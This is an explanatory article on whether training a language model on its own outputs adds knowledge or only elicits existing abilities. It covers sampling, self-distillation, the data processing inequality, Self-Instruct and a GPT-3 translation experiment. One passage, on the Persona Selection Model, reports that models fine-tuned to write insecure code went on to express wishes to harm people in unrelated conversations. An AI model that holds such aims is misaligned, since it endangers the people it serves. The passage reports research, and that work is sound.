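# Does fine-tuning a language model on its own outputs only elicit what it already knows?

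## What does training a model on its own outputs involve?

To fine-tune a language model on its own outputs, developers have the model write text and then train it further on some or all of that text. They use this method to improve how models follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write code. It often works, even though a model would seem to have nothing to learn from text it wrote itself. The usual explanation is that the training brings out abilities the model already had.

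### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Picking one, appending it and repeating the step produces a response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product with one factor per token:

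p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on training language models, Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for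 AI made by training that Llama model further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The base model could already produce the name, and the further training changed the text around it.

A program usually produces text by sampling, which means drawing each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Two settings, temperature and truncation, change those probabilities. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2, and about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. Raising the temperature therefore makes unlikely tokens more probable, and lowering it favours the most probable token. Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps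 the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, using k = 2 at T = 2 removes the third token and rescales the other two probabilities to about 0.59 and 0.41.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a chosen set of prompts with example responses. It minimizes the same loss as pretraining, the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of each response, so the model's probabilities move toward the examples. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the data are the model's own samples, drawn at temperature 1 with nothing removed, the two already match, and on average there is nothing to correct. A recipe that works reliably must therefore change the data, for example by sampling at another temperature, discarding some samples, or giving the model extra help when it writes them.

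In reinforcement learning, the other main method, the model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. This requires no example responses to copy. Training usually also penalizes large departures from the starting model.

### Distillation with and without a stronger teacher

Distillation, in the loose sense now common, means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Its success is easy to explain. As the blogger dblalock points out, if a weaker model improves after training on examples written by GPT-4, that is because GPT-4 had a better training set, and some of what that set contained has passed to the student.

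*UniSD* (2026) defines self-distillation as training in which the supervision comes from the model's own behaviour, without a stronger teacher. Outside information can still enter the training. In the UniSD set-up, the teacher and student are copies of the same model, but only the teacher receives material such as the correct answer with a worked rationale. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call such material privileged because the deployed model will not normally receive it. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, describes a commercial case in which the outside information was a list of common bugs. To train its coding model Composer 2.5, the company Cursor had a judge compare the model's attempts with the list and insert a hint where it found a bug. The same model served as teacher and student, learning to produce without the hint the continuation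 it had given with it.

### One prompt through the loop

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on writing a function that returns the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A single sample from Codex passed the problem's tests with probability 0.17. Suppose a developer wanted to train Codex on its own answers to this problem.

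1. Sampling. The developer draws 100 responses. About 17 are correct programs and 83 are not.
2. Filtering, which is optional. The developer runs all 100 through the tests and keeps those that pass. Without tests, the developer could ask the model to judge its own answers, or skip the step and keep everything.
3. Training. Supervised fine-tuning on the 17 survivors makes them, and programs like them, more probable after this prompt. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses lose what these gain.

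The developer hopes that, over thousands of prompts, the change carries over to problems outside the set. The improved model can then write the data for another round. In this example, the model wrote all 17 programs, and the tests selected them from its output.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe much the same loop as generation, reward and optimisation. Many recipes need the reward stage, but the paper goes too far in calling it indispensable. Its argument is that a response has no label until something decides whether it is good. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), which does rely on such a stage, the model answers unlabelled questions many times, checks its own answers in several stages, and trains on those that pass. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), a team at Apple used no correctness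 signal and changed only the temperature and truncation. They sampled one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty replies and one-line stubs, and trained on the rest. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 55.3% of the problems in a coding benchmark at the first attempt, up from 42.4%.

### Where outside signals enter

An outside signal is anything in the training loop that does not come from the model. Such signals can enter in more places than the phrase "trained on its own outputs" suggests.

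| Outside signal | Where it enters | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Before sampling | Which tasks matter, and any facts in their wording |
| Seed examples | In the prompt, as patterns to imitate | A format, a standard of quality, a range of tasks |
| Principles | When the model criticises or ranks its answers | The developer's preferences among answers |
| Filters | After sampling | The judgement of people or of another model |
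| Tests and answer keys | After sampling, or in a teacher's prompt | Which answers are correct |
| Documents | In the prompt during sampling | Facts |

Self-Instruct, an influential early method, expands a small set of human-written instructions into a large one, so its outside signal is the seed examples. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for its Claude models, adds written principles. Documents can be a less obvious outside source. Yang and colleagues describe a method in which the model answers the same question with and without documents. The developers assume that the answer written with documents is better and train the model to prefer it. The model wrote both answers, but the difference between them may be facts from the documents.

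Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, use a much stricter setup. Their closed loop starts from a model and prompts without answers, and the model has to produce every solution, score and preference itself. They worked mainly with puzzles in which the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. One round of training on the model's own verdicts raised the share of puzzles solved by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 31.0% to 40.7%. When a program instead checked the answers against the known solutions, one round from the same starting model raised it to 46.6%.

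Even in this loop, the puzzles came from outside, and the researchers started with a model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions rather than a base model. They chose the tuned version because it had to serve as its own verifier, the procedure that judges whether an answer is correct. What the model "already had" therefore includes whatever that tuning added. Papers also differ in what they mean when they report that a model improved itself. Yang and colleagues allow teacher models and external verifiers under the name of self-improvement, provided the loop runs without continuing human work.

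### What "new" can mean

The word "new" is at least as ambiguous as the word "self". It can describe a fact that the model's earlier training neither contained nor implied, such as the result of an election held after pretraining ended. The model cannot reach such a fact by reasoning. It can also describe a conclusion that follows from what the model already has but that the model has not yet drawn. For example, the statements in a knights-and-knaves puzzle may settle who is lying, but with eight people the solver still has to work out which of 256 possible combinations is correct. A third meaning is more reliable behaviour, as when the model that wrote a correct program 17 times in 100 now writes one 80 times in 100.

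Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose separating elicitation from capability creation by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of samples, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviour within that reach more probable, while capability creation extends the reach. The budget is needed because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to practically every string of tokens. A program that picks letters at random does too, so being able to produce an answer at all doesn't show that a model knows it. Some behaviour that seems absent after a single attempt appears within a few hundred. Other behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom gets through. Li and Liu do not offer one agreed way to measure reach, so anyone who says that training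 created a capability has to state the budget they used.

The usual way to name it is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the special case of a single attempt. If one sample succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent samples succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues give Codex's single-sample rates on three problems as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which yields the following:

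| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number in a list | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Sum the odd numbers at even positions | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
| Decode a scrambled string | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Average (pass@k) | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. For n = 5, c = 1 and k = 2, the result is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

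A high pass@k does not mean that a user would get the right answer, because someone or something still has to pick it out of the samples. Codex-S, a further-tuned version of Codex, solved 37.7% of a set of 164 problems with one sample. With 100 samples and the tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, instead of using the tests, gave 44.5%. So for many problems, the model generated a correct program but gave an incorrect one a higher average log-probability.

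If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@100 unchanged, the model has probably become more reliable rather than gained a new ability. A rise in pass@k at large k, on problems the starting model almost never solved, is better evidence that training created one. The comparison also depends on sampling temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

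### The claim in dispute

The claim is that self-generated data adds no knowledge to the model that produced it, but that training on this data changes the model's behaviour by making it use some of its existing abilities more often.

The main support for the information statement is the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) take a related view in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, calling repeated self-training "essentially an information reprocessing process". The behaviour statement fits what Lambert calls the elicitation theory of post-training, in which later training extracts a great deal of ability that the base model already has but does not show when completing text. Lambert thinks the theory probably holds only for light training, and not for the heavy reinforcement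 learning behind frontier models.

Few people deny that training a model on its own outputs changes its behaviour. But even if a closed loop adds no new facts, it may do more than elicit what the model already knows, because it may yield conclusions the starting model could not have reached within any reasonable budget. The claim that closed loops only elicit knowledge therefore also requires that they produce no such conclusions. Qi and colleagues give this some support, since their loops brought out latent abilities but did not reliably teach the model to solve much harder problems. dblalock argues that the inequality does not limit useful training data as long as the model can generate good samples and a filter can recognise them. In the programming work that the post cites, however, the filter checks whether the generated solution works, which is an outside signal.

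## Why might a model be unable to learn anything new from itself?

The argument that a model cannot learn anything new from its own text rests on a theorem and a short calculation. The theorem, the data processing inequality, limits how much information about the world the model's weights (its parameters) can contain, no matter how many rounds of this training follow. The calculation shows that training on unfiltered samples from the model does not, on average, push its weights in any direction.

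### The data processing inequality

The mutual information between X and Z, written I(X; Z), is the average drop in uncertainty about X from learning Z. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Z are independent.

Suppose a coin toss settles the gender, X, of a new French noun. A reader who has never seen the noun has one bit of uncertainty about X. Only one text, D, uses the noun, and it gives the wrong gender with probability 0.1, so it carries about 0.53 bits about X. If someone copies the gender from D and independently makes a mistake with probability 0.1, the copy, Z, is wrong with probability 0.18 and carries about 0.32 bits. A more careful copyist could preserve more of the information, but no copy made from D alone could carry more than about 0.53 bits about X.

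The data processing inequality is the general form of this limit. It applies whenever Z depends on X only through D, a relation that mathematicians write as X → D → Z and call a Markov chain. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a compact proof. It uses the chain rule, by which the information that D and Z together carry about X equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. The rule works in either order:

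I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D)

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information Z adds about X once D is known. In a Markov chain this is zero, because Z depends on X only through D. Setting the two lines equal then gives I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z). The subtracted term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D).

The random draws in sampling and training do not get around the limit, because draws that are independent of X carry no information about it. The copyist would learn nothing more about the noun by tossing more coins.

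### From the theorem to the training loop

For a language model that trains on its own text, the chain is

world → training text → weights → outputs → new weights

A model's weights cannot contain more information about the world than its training text did, and its outputs cannot contain more than its weights. The step from the outputs to the fine-tuned weights needs more care, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so the new weights depend on both those and the outputs.

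Wang and colleagues allow for this. They write Pₜ for the weights at round t, Qₜ for the text the model generates in that round, and X for the capability it is supposed to acquire. Their chain is X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁. Since the generated text is a product of the weights and random noise, the weights and the text together carry no more about X than the weights do alone:

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ, Qₜ; X) = I(Pₜ; X)

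They call this result Generative Containment. The same bound applies to every round, so after a thousand rounds the weights still carry no more about X than they did at the start. It holds for every way of generating text and every training method that meet these assumptions:

- The procedure that generates the text uses nothing about X except what the weights contain. Documents and human-written examples break this assumption, and so can prompts from outside.
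- The training procedure, including any filter, uses nothing about X beyond the weights and the generated text. A test suite or an answer key breaks this one.
- The random draws are independent of X.

Developers can break these assumptions without noticing. For example, Wang and colleagues compare rules for choosing which round's model to keep, one of which uses accuracy on held-out problems. A developer who follows this rule lets the answers to those problems influence the final weights, even if the model never trains on them.

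The inequality sets an upper limit on information but does not imply that any will be lost. Li and colleagues accept that a closed loop could in principle preserve all its information, but expect losses in practice from finite samples and training errors. In their own work, they trained a judge model to infer the unstated requirements in a conversation and decide whether a response met them, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Li and colleagues say this is exactly what the inequality predicts, but the inequality also allows for a judge that never changes. The drift must have had a further cause, such as a slight bias toward severity that each round passed on to the next.

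A simple calculation shows how outside data can limit such drift. Consider one average property of the model's text, such as sentence length, and suppose that a share α of each round's training text comes from outside and the rest from the model. Each round then removes a fraction α of the existing error and adds a new random error with variance σ². With α = 0.1, the variance of the accumulated error levels off at about 5.3σ². With α = 0, nothing pulls the average back, and the variance reaches 100σ² after 100 rounds. Limiting the drift therefore requires a continuing supply of outside text, not just an initial one. An exact checker, such as a program that runs the model's code, can also limit drift because its standard stays fixed, but a judge trained on the loop's own output cannot, because it drifts along with the model.

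### Why unfiltered samples give training no direction

The inequality does not determine how training on self-generated text will change the weights. A short calculation shows why training on unfiltered samples drawn at temperature 1 will, on average, not change them.

Write θ for the weights and p_θ(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The gradient ∇ log p_θ(y | x) is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as that weight changes. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights along the average of these gradients over the training examples. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one whatever the weights are, so the sum does not change when the weights do:

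Σ p_θ(y | x) = 1, and therefore Σ ∇p_θ(y | x) = 0

By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇p = p × ∇ log p. Substituting this gives

Σ p_θ(y | x) × ∇ log p_θ(y | x) = 0

The left side is the average gradient over responses sampled from the model. Each sample's gradient changes the weights to make that sample more probable, but on average these changes cancel.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and gives the right one with probability 0.17 and the wrong one with probability 0.83. Its single weight is the log-odds of the right answer. When the model is trained on its own samples, the gradient is +0.83 for a right sample and −0.17 for a wrong one. Right samples have larger gradients but come up less often, so the average gradient is 0.17 × 0.83 − 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.

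If the developer discards the wrong samples, the average gradient becomes +0.83 and the model improves. If the developer keeps everything but samples at temperature 0.5, only about 4% of the samples are right, the average gradient is about −0.13, and the right answer becomes even rarer. Changing the temperature gives training a direction, but that direction depends on which answers the model already favours, not on which are true. Wang and colleagues note that the expected gradient would be zero without restrictions on sampling. They explain that their temperature of 0.7, top-p truncation and filtering all cut off unlikely outputs, so training moves probability toward outputs that were already likely.

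The cancellation is exact only on average and only at the starting weights. A batch of 100 samples from the two-answer model typically contains between 13 and 21 right answers, and training moves the model slightly toward the share in that batch. If training reuses the same batch, later steps keep moving the model toward that share.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study a loop that draws new samples from the current model at every step. They show that the weights form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its present value. They also prove that, under a condition on how entropy curves as the weights change, sampling noise still lowers the expected entropy of the model's responses, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. In the two-answer model, for example, moving one answer's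 probability from 0.17 to either 0.13 or 0.21 with equal chance lowers the entropy from 0.658 bits to an average of 0.649.

The same proof covers training that makes every sample less probable, even though one might expect this to spread the probabilities out. Huang and colleagues also tried this kind of training. Their theory implied that occasional sharp drops in entropy would outweigh the more frequent rises, and they observed such drops.

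### Gwern Branwen's argument

In *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), the blogger harsimony asked whether a model could improve without limit by training on short stories it had written. harsimony guessed that the model would gain little without a filter, and that with one it could improve until the filter could no longer distinguish good stories from very good ones. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in a comment that the filter was secondary and that the question to ask was "where is new information coming from?"

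Branwen argues that the rules of the board game Go supply everything a program needs to learn it. A program such as DeepMind's AlphaGo can discover what the rules imply by playing as many games as its computing power allows. But French speakers settle much of their language by convention, so a model can't work out a noun's gender just by thinking if its original training held no hint of it.

Branwen's main example was an OpenAI experiment in which a small version of the language model GPT-3 became much better at translating French by training on translations from a large version. Branwen argued that the sample translations could contain only very little information about French, so the small model must already have had the ability. On this account, the small model behaves like a mixture of many sub-models, each of which treats the prompt as a different kind of task. The good translator ranks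 near the top but not first, and fine-tuning moves it into first place.

Some invented numbers show why this could take so little information. Suppose the good translator has 5% of the weight in the mixture, and each training example is twice as probable under it as under the others. Its odds start at 1 to 19 and double with every example. After ten examples they are 1,024 to 19, and the good translator has 98% of the weight. Each doubling is one bit of evidence, so ten bits were enough to select it. Learning the genders of 10,000 unfamiliar nouns, by contrast, could take up to 10,000 bits. The sub-models are only a way of picturing the network, and Branwen did not claim to have found them inside GPT-3.

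The zero-gradient result implies that training on samples from the whole mixture would, on average, leave every sub-model's weight unchanged. The good translator gains weight only if something else, such as a helpful prompt or a vote among many samples, makes the training text favour it. Branwen likewise treats majority voting as a way to promote good sub-models without adding information.

The picture also explains why Branwen called self-training "a trick that only works once", since a sub-model with 98% of the weight has almost nothing left to gain. Branwen allowed that a few more rounds might tidy up the result, and experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains can continue for quite a few rounds. In one method they tested, R-Zero, a model writes its own questions and is then trained toward its own majority answers. Accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark peaked at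 48.7% in the ninth round and fell to 44.3% by the fifteenth. The gains ran out, as Branwen expected, though each round may have delivered only part of a single boost.

Branwen also used the argument to warn that a model a hundred times smaller than another may not be as harmless as it looks, if training can reveal an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Only experiments can settle whether a particular small model has such an ability.

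### The GPT-3 translation experiment

The experiment itself was less closed than Branwen's summary of it. Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, worked with four small GPT-3 models, which had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and with the full model, which had 175 billion. They proceeded as follows:

1. The full GPT-3 translated 2,048 sentences, half from English to French and half from French to English, with no examples in its prompt.
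2. A model translated 4 million English sentences and 4 million French ones. Each prompt included three of the earlier translations as a pattern to follow.
3. The researchers removed the patterns and fine-tuned a small model on the resulting pairs, so that it learned to translate without them.
4. They reversed the pairs, so that the small model now received a machine translation and learned to produce the original human sentence. This is called backtranslation. They then ran 40 more rounds of it, with a million new translations in each direction per round.

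The small model wrote the translations in step 2 itself in one version of the experiment, and the full GPT-3 wrote them in the other. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-French translation, which measure overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Stage | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, with examples in the prompt | 1.2 | 14.3 |
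| After training on its own translations | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| After the first backtranslation | 7.9 | 34.7 |
| After 40 more rounds | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| After training on GPT-3's translations instead, before any backtranslation | 34.1 | 37.1 |

The larger of these two models fits Branwen's account well. Training on its own translations raised its score from 14.3 to 22.2, even though it no longer had examples in its prompt. A test without training is stronger evidence. With no examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 2.8 from English to French. When Han and colleagues put its own earlier translations into the prompt as examples, it scored 14.3, the same as with examples written by the full GPT-3. The model had written the French in those examples itself, so they can hardly have taught it any French. They must have helped by showing it what kind of text to write. Han and colleagues likewise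 concluded that their models were "merely misaligned rather than deficient in knowledge about French".

The 125-million-parameter model is a much weaker case. Training on its own translations did not improve it, while training on GPT-3's raised its score to 34.1. The small model may already have known the necessary French but produced samples too poor to bring it out. But GPT-3's samples could also have taught it a good deal. Even at ten words each, four million sentences would make 40 million words of French, every sentence paired with its English original, from a model 1,400 times larger. That is ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher, and we cannot tell from the scores how much of the gain was new knowledge.

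Both versions of the experiment also used real French. Han and colleagues took about 20 million French sentences from a standard translation dataset, and took their English sentences from a different part of it so that the two sets were not translations of each other. Backtranslation trained the models to produce those French sentences. In the self-trained version, the small model made nearly all its progress during backtranslation, so it may have been learning French from text written by people.

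### What the theorem does not limit

A model's accuracy can be raised from zero to 100% without adding any information to its answers. Suppose a model answers every question on a true-or-false test incorrectly. Its answers still identify the truth about every question, because reversing them makes them all correct. The developer only has to know that they need reversing, which is a single bit for the whole test.

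Real models also answer less accurately than their information would allow. Wang and colleagues ran a loop in which a small Qwen base model wrote its own questions and trained toward its own majority answers, with a rule that stopped the loop when new rounds added little. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, rose from 37.2% to 56.5%. If nothing from outside entered the loop, the weights held no more information about those subjects at the end than at the start. Part of the gain may reflect a base model learning to answer in the expected form. The inequality does limit accuracy to the best score anyone could achieve using only the information in the weights, but nobody knows how to calculate that score for a real model.

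The inequality also ignores how much computation is needed. In the theorem's sense, the rules of chess already contain all the information about which moves are best. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whatever AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, has added to human understanding of the game must therefore be something other than information in this sense.

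Once an outside signal S enters the loop, a looser bound applies. Li and colleagues write Zₜ for the weights and derive

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term, the information that S carries about X beyond what the weights already contain, can be quite small. A pass-or-fail verdict on one sample carries at most one bit, and less when the result is easy to predict. Each verdict carries at most 0.66 bits on average for the problem that Codex solved with probability 0.17, and at most 0.045 bits for the one it solved with probability 0.005. A pass on that harder problem would carry 7.6 bits, but it happens on average only once in 200 samples. Verdicts therefore supply little information per sample on the problems a model almost never solves, where a new ability would show.

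harsimony made a similar point about Go in reply to Branwen. A player who always beats a random opponent, or always loses to a superhuman one, learns nothing from the results because they are predictable. Branwen answered that the moves are still informative. A single loss to a superhuman opponent shows the player the best move in about 80 positions, so a richer signal can teach a great deal where a verdict of win or loss teaches nothing.

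Li and colleagues add that the signal has to stay stable while the model changes, and they count a frozen judge as an outside signal. But if the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, its verdicts derive from the starting weights. They can restore information that later rounds have lost, but unlike an answer key or a new document, they cannot raise the model above its starting level.

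## Why does a model follow instructions better after training on its own text?

A base model may respond to "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake". This continuation is sensible, because pretraining text contains lists of requests as well as recipes. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* to explain what instruction tuning has to correct. On the reshaping view, the base model can already write the recipe, and fine-tuning makes it do so more often. Branwen's picture of a network as many sub-models is one version of this view. If the view is right, training on text with no new facts, or even with many errors, can make a model much more useful.

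### The base model as a mixture of tasks

Let z stand for a task the model might be performing when it reads a prompt, such as answering a question, extending a list of questions or continuing a forum thread. The probability of a response is then a sum over these tasks:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The factor p(z | x) is the weight the model gives to task z after reading prompt x. The factor p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes y if it is performing that task. Fine-tuning can change either factor, and the reshaping view is that it mainly changes the task weights.

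Suppose the answering task has a weight of 0.2 on a set of quiz questions and gives the right answer 70% of the time, while all the other tasks give wrong answers. The model's visible accuracy is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. If fine-tuning raises the weight to 0.95, accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5%, even though the model has learned no new facts. Changing the weight alone cannot raise accuracy above 70%.

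More sampling would reveal the same ability without training. Suppose the 70% consists of questions the model always gets right when it answers. With 20 samples per question, the model would produce at least one right answer to about 69% of the questions before training and 70% after. Training would raise pass@1 by more than 50 points but pass@20 by only about one point.

Any probability distribution can be divided into parts in many ways, so the formula alone proves nothing about language models. It becomes a real claim only if the parts are tasks whose weights can rise and fall as a whole. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built an artificial case in which this is true. They generated each training document by first drawing a hidden concept, which then determined how the text continued. A real-world counterpart is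 the short biography, which typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

Xie and colleagues proved that as a prompt includes more examples of one concept, the weight moves entirely to that concept, provided it is distinct enough from the others. Each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a factor that is below one on average, so the relative weights of the wrong concepts shrink exponentially. Small networks trained on this text learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended heavily on the hidden concepts.

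Real language models fit this theory less neatly. A Bayesian reasoner's predictions should not change, on average, when it reads samples of them, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models' predictions do. A prompt may therefore change how much weight a model gives each task without the network computing the formula. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) applies the same Bayesian theory to supervised fine-tuning, with pretraining as the prior and the examples as the evidence. In this view, tasks that pretraining supported only weakly start with a lower prior probability.

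*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, proposes a version in which the model chooses between characters instead of tasks. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of the evidence comes from models that were trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding requests and then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, in which case the code no longer suggested a malicious or careless author. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and it allows that refining the Assistant may also change what it can do.

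### Testing whether the ability was already there

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models already connect instructions with suitable responses. For each instruction, they compared the probability a model assigned to the proper response with the probability it assigned to a good response to another instruction. The base model Llama-2-7B gave the proper response the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and a version tuned to follow instructions did so in 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. Tuning did not improve either model's score. This is an easy test, however, because a response about the wrong topic is obviously a mismatch. A model could pass it without being able to tell a good tiramisu recipe from a bad one.

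They then trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the instructions removed, so the data didn't show which request each response answered. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons with a model trained on instructions and responses together, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%. They also combined the base model's probabilities with those of three hand-written rules, without changing its weights. The rules slowly raised the probability of stopping, penalized repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. This combination won 24.4%.

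Three such rules can hardly have contained any knowledge about recipes or biographies. The model with these rules still performed much worse than the tuned one, so they do not account for everything that tuning does. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that alignment training teaches mainly format and style, is broader than these experiments can support.

### Seed examples and Self-Instruct

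The responses in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments came from an existing dataset. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the model write nearly all of the data. They began with GPT-3 as it was after pretraining and with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one instruction and one worked example. The method has five steps:

1. Writing instructions. A prompt lists eight instructions, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continues the list. This puts to use the same tendency that makes a base model bad at following instructions.
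2. Sorting. GPT-3 decides whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. The prompt shows it 31 of the seed tasks as examples.
3. Writing examples. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then the output. For classification it writes the answer first, because otherwise the inputs lean toward one answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote sentences without any.
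4. Filtering. A program removes instructions that closely resemble earlier ones or mention things such as images, which a text model cannot process. It also removes duplicates and malformed examples, but it does not check whether the answers are right.
5. Training. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on the result, which came to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

Self-Instruct tested GPT-3 before and after training it on its own text, using 119 unfamiliar tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. The model's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations. On 252 newly written instructions closer to everyday use, human judges rated the self-trained model's answers acceptable only 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT's.

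The 33 points probably exaggerate how much the model's answers improved. The score, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer, and the original GPT-3 often repeated itself and kept writing after it had answered. Suppose the reference answer is "yes", and a model writes "yes" followed by 39 other words. All of the reference appears in the output, but only one fortieth of the output matches the reference. In its usual form, ROUGE-L combines these two shares into a score of about 5 out of 100. A model with the same knowledge that wrote only "yes" would score 100.

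The quality of the training data also supports the reshaping view. In a sample of 200 examples, one researcher judged 92% of the instructions valid but only 58% of the outputs correct. Wang, Kordi and colleagues suggest that the faulty outputs still helped because most had the right format or were partly correct. The gains on Super-NaturalInstructions levelled off after only hundreds of training instructions, while the gains on the everyday instructions continued until about 16,000.

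Correct answers still made a difference. When the researchers had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs and trained GPT-3 on those instead, GPT-3 did 10 percentage points better in the human evaluation. Some of that gain may again be due to format, but it came from distillation rather than from GPT-3's own text.

In the original method, the only material from outside the model was the 175 seed tasks, the wording of the prompts and the rules of the filter. The seed tasks gave GPT-3 examples of instructions with good answers, and GPT-3 generated the other instructions and answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues expected the method to help least with uncommon tasks, because those are rare in pretraining text. The same follows from the mixture account, since giving a task more weight helps little if the model performs it badly.

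In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took documents from the web and had a model write instructions that the documents could answer. The model, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on a small set of seed examples, then selected the best pairs for training. After two rounds, it beat every other non-distilled LLaMA-based model on a public leaderboard. Much more of the training text came from outside the model than in Self-Instruct, because people had written all the answers taken from the web. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from facts or writing skills in those documents.

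### Moving a prompt into the weights

A prompt can make a base model more likely to answer a request, without any training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and put them before each new request to a base model. The model then continued in the same way. But the prompt was about 4,600 words long, and the model had to process it every time.

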